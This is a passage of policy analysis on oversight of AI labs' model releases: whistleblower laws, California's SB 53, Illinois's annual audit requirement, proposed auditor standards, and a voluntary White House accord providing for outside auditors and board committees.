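New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower rules to cover breaches of the AI Act.

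These laws would help a safety leader who left over a release. Before leaving, the leader could tell California's attorney general what the tests had found, and a confidentiality agreement could not lawfully prevent a report that SB 53 covers. Staff who stayed could do the same. But quarterly reports to directors are too slow for a launch a week away, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to postpone a launch.

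### Audits and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. If a lab releases a model every two months, each audit will cover about six releases, and the auditor will see most of them only after release. An annual audit is better suited to finding patterns, such as testing that became shorter after a change of leader and stayed short. To find these patterns, the auditor needs the lab to keep records and has to ask for tests that staff cancelled as well as those they finished.

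OpenAI supports more independent assessment in principle, and in *AI policy window* it backed two California bills, SB 813 on a system for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Standards for auditors would ease the concern that labs choose their own evaluators, because a lab could choose only from people who met the standards.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. An auditor who reports to such a committee could tell directors about a missed test even if the safety leader had left and their acting replacement said nothing. However, the accord is voluntary, so dismissing the auditor the week before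 a release would violate the agreement but would not be illegal.
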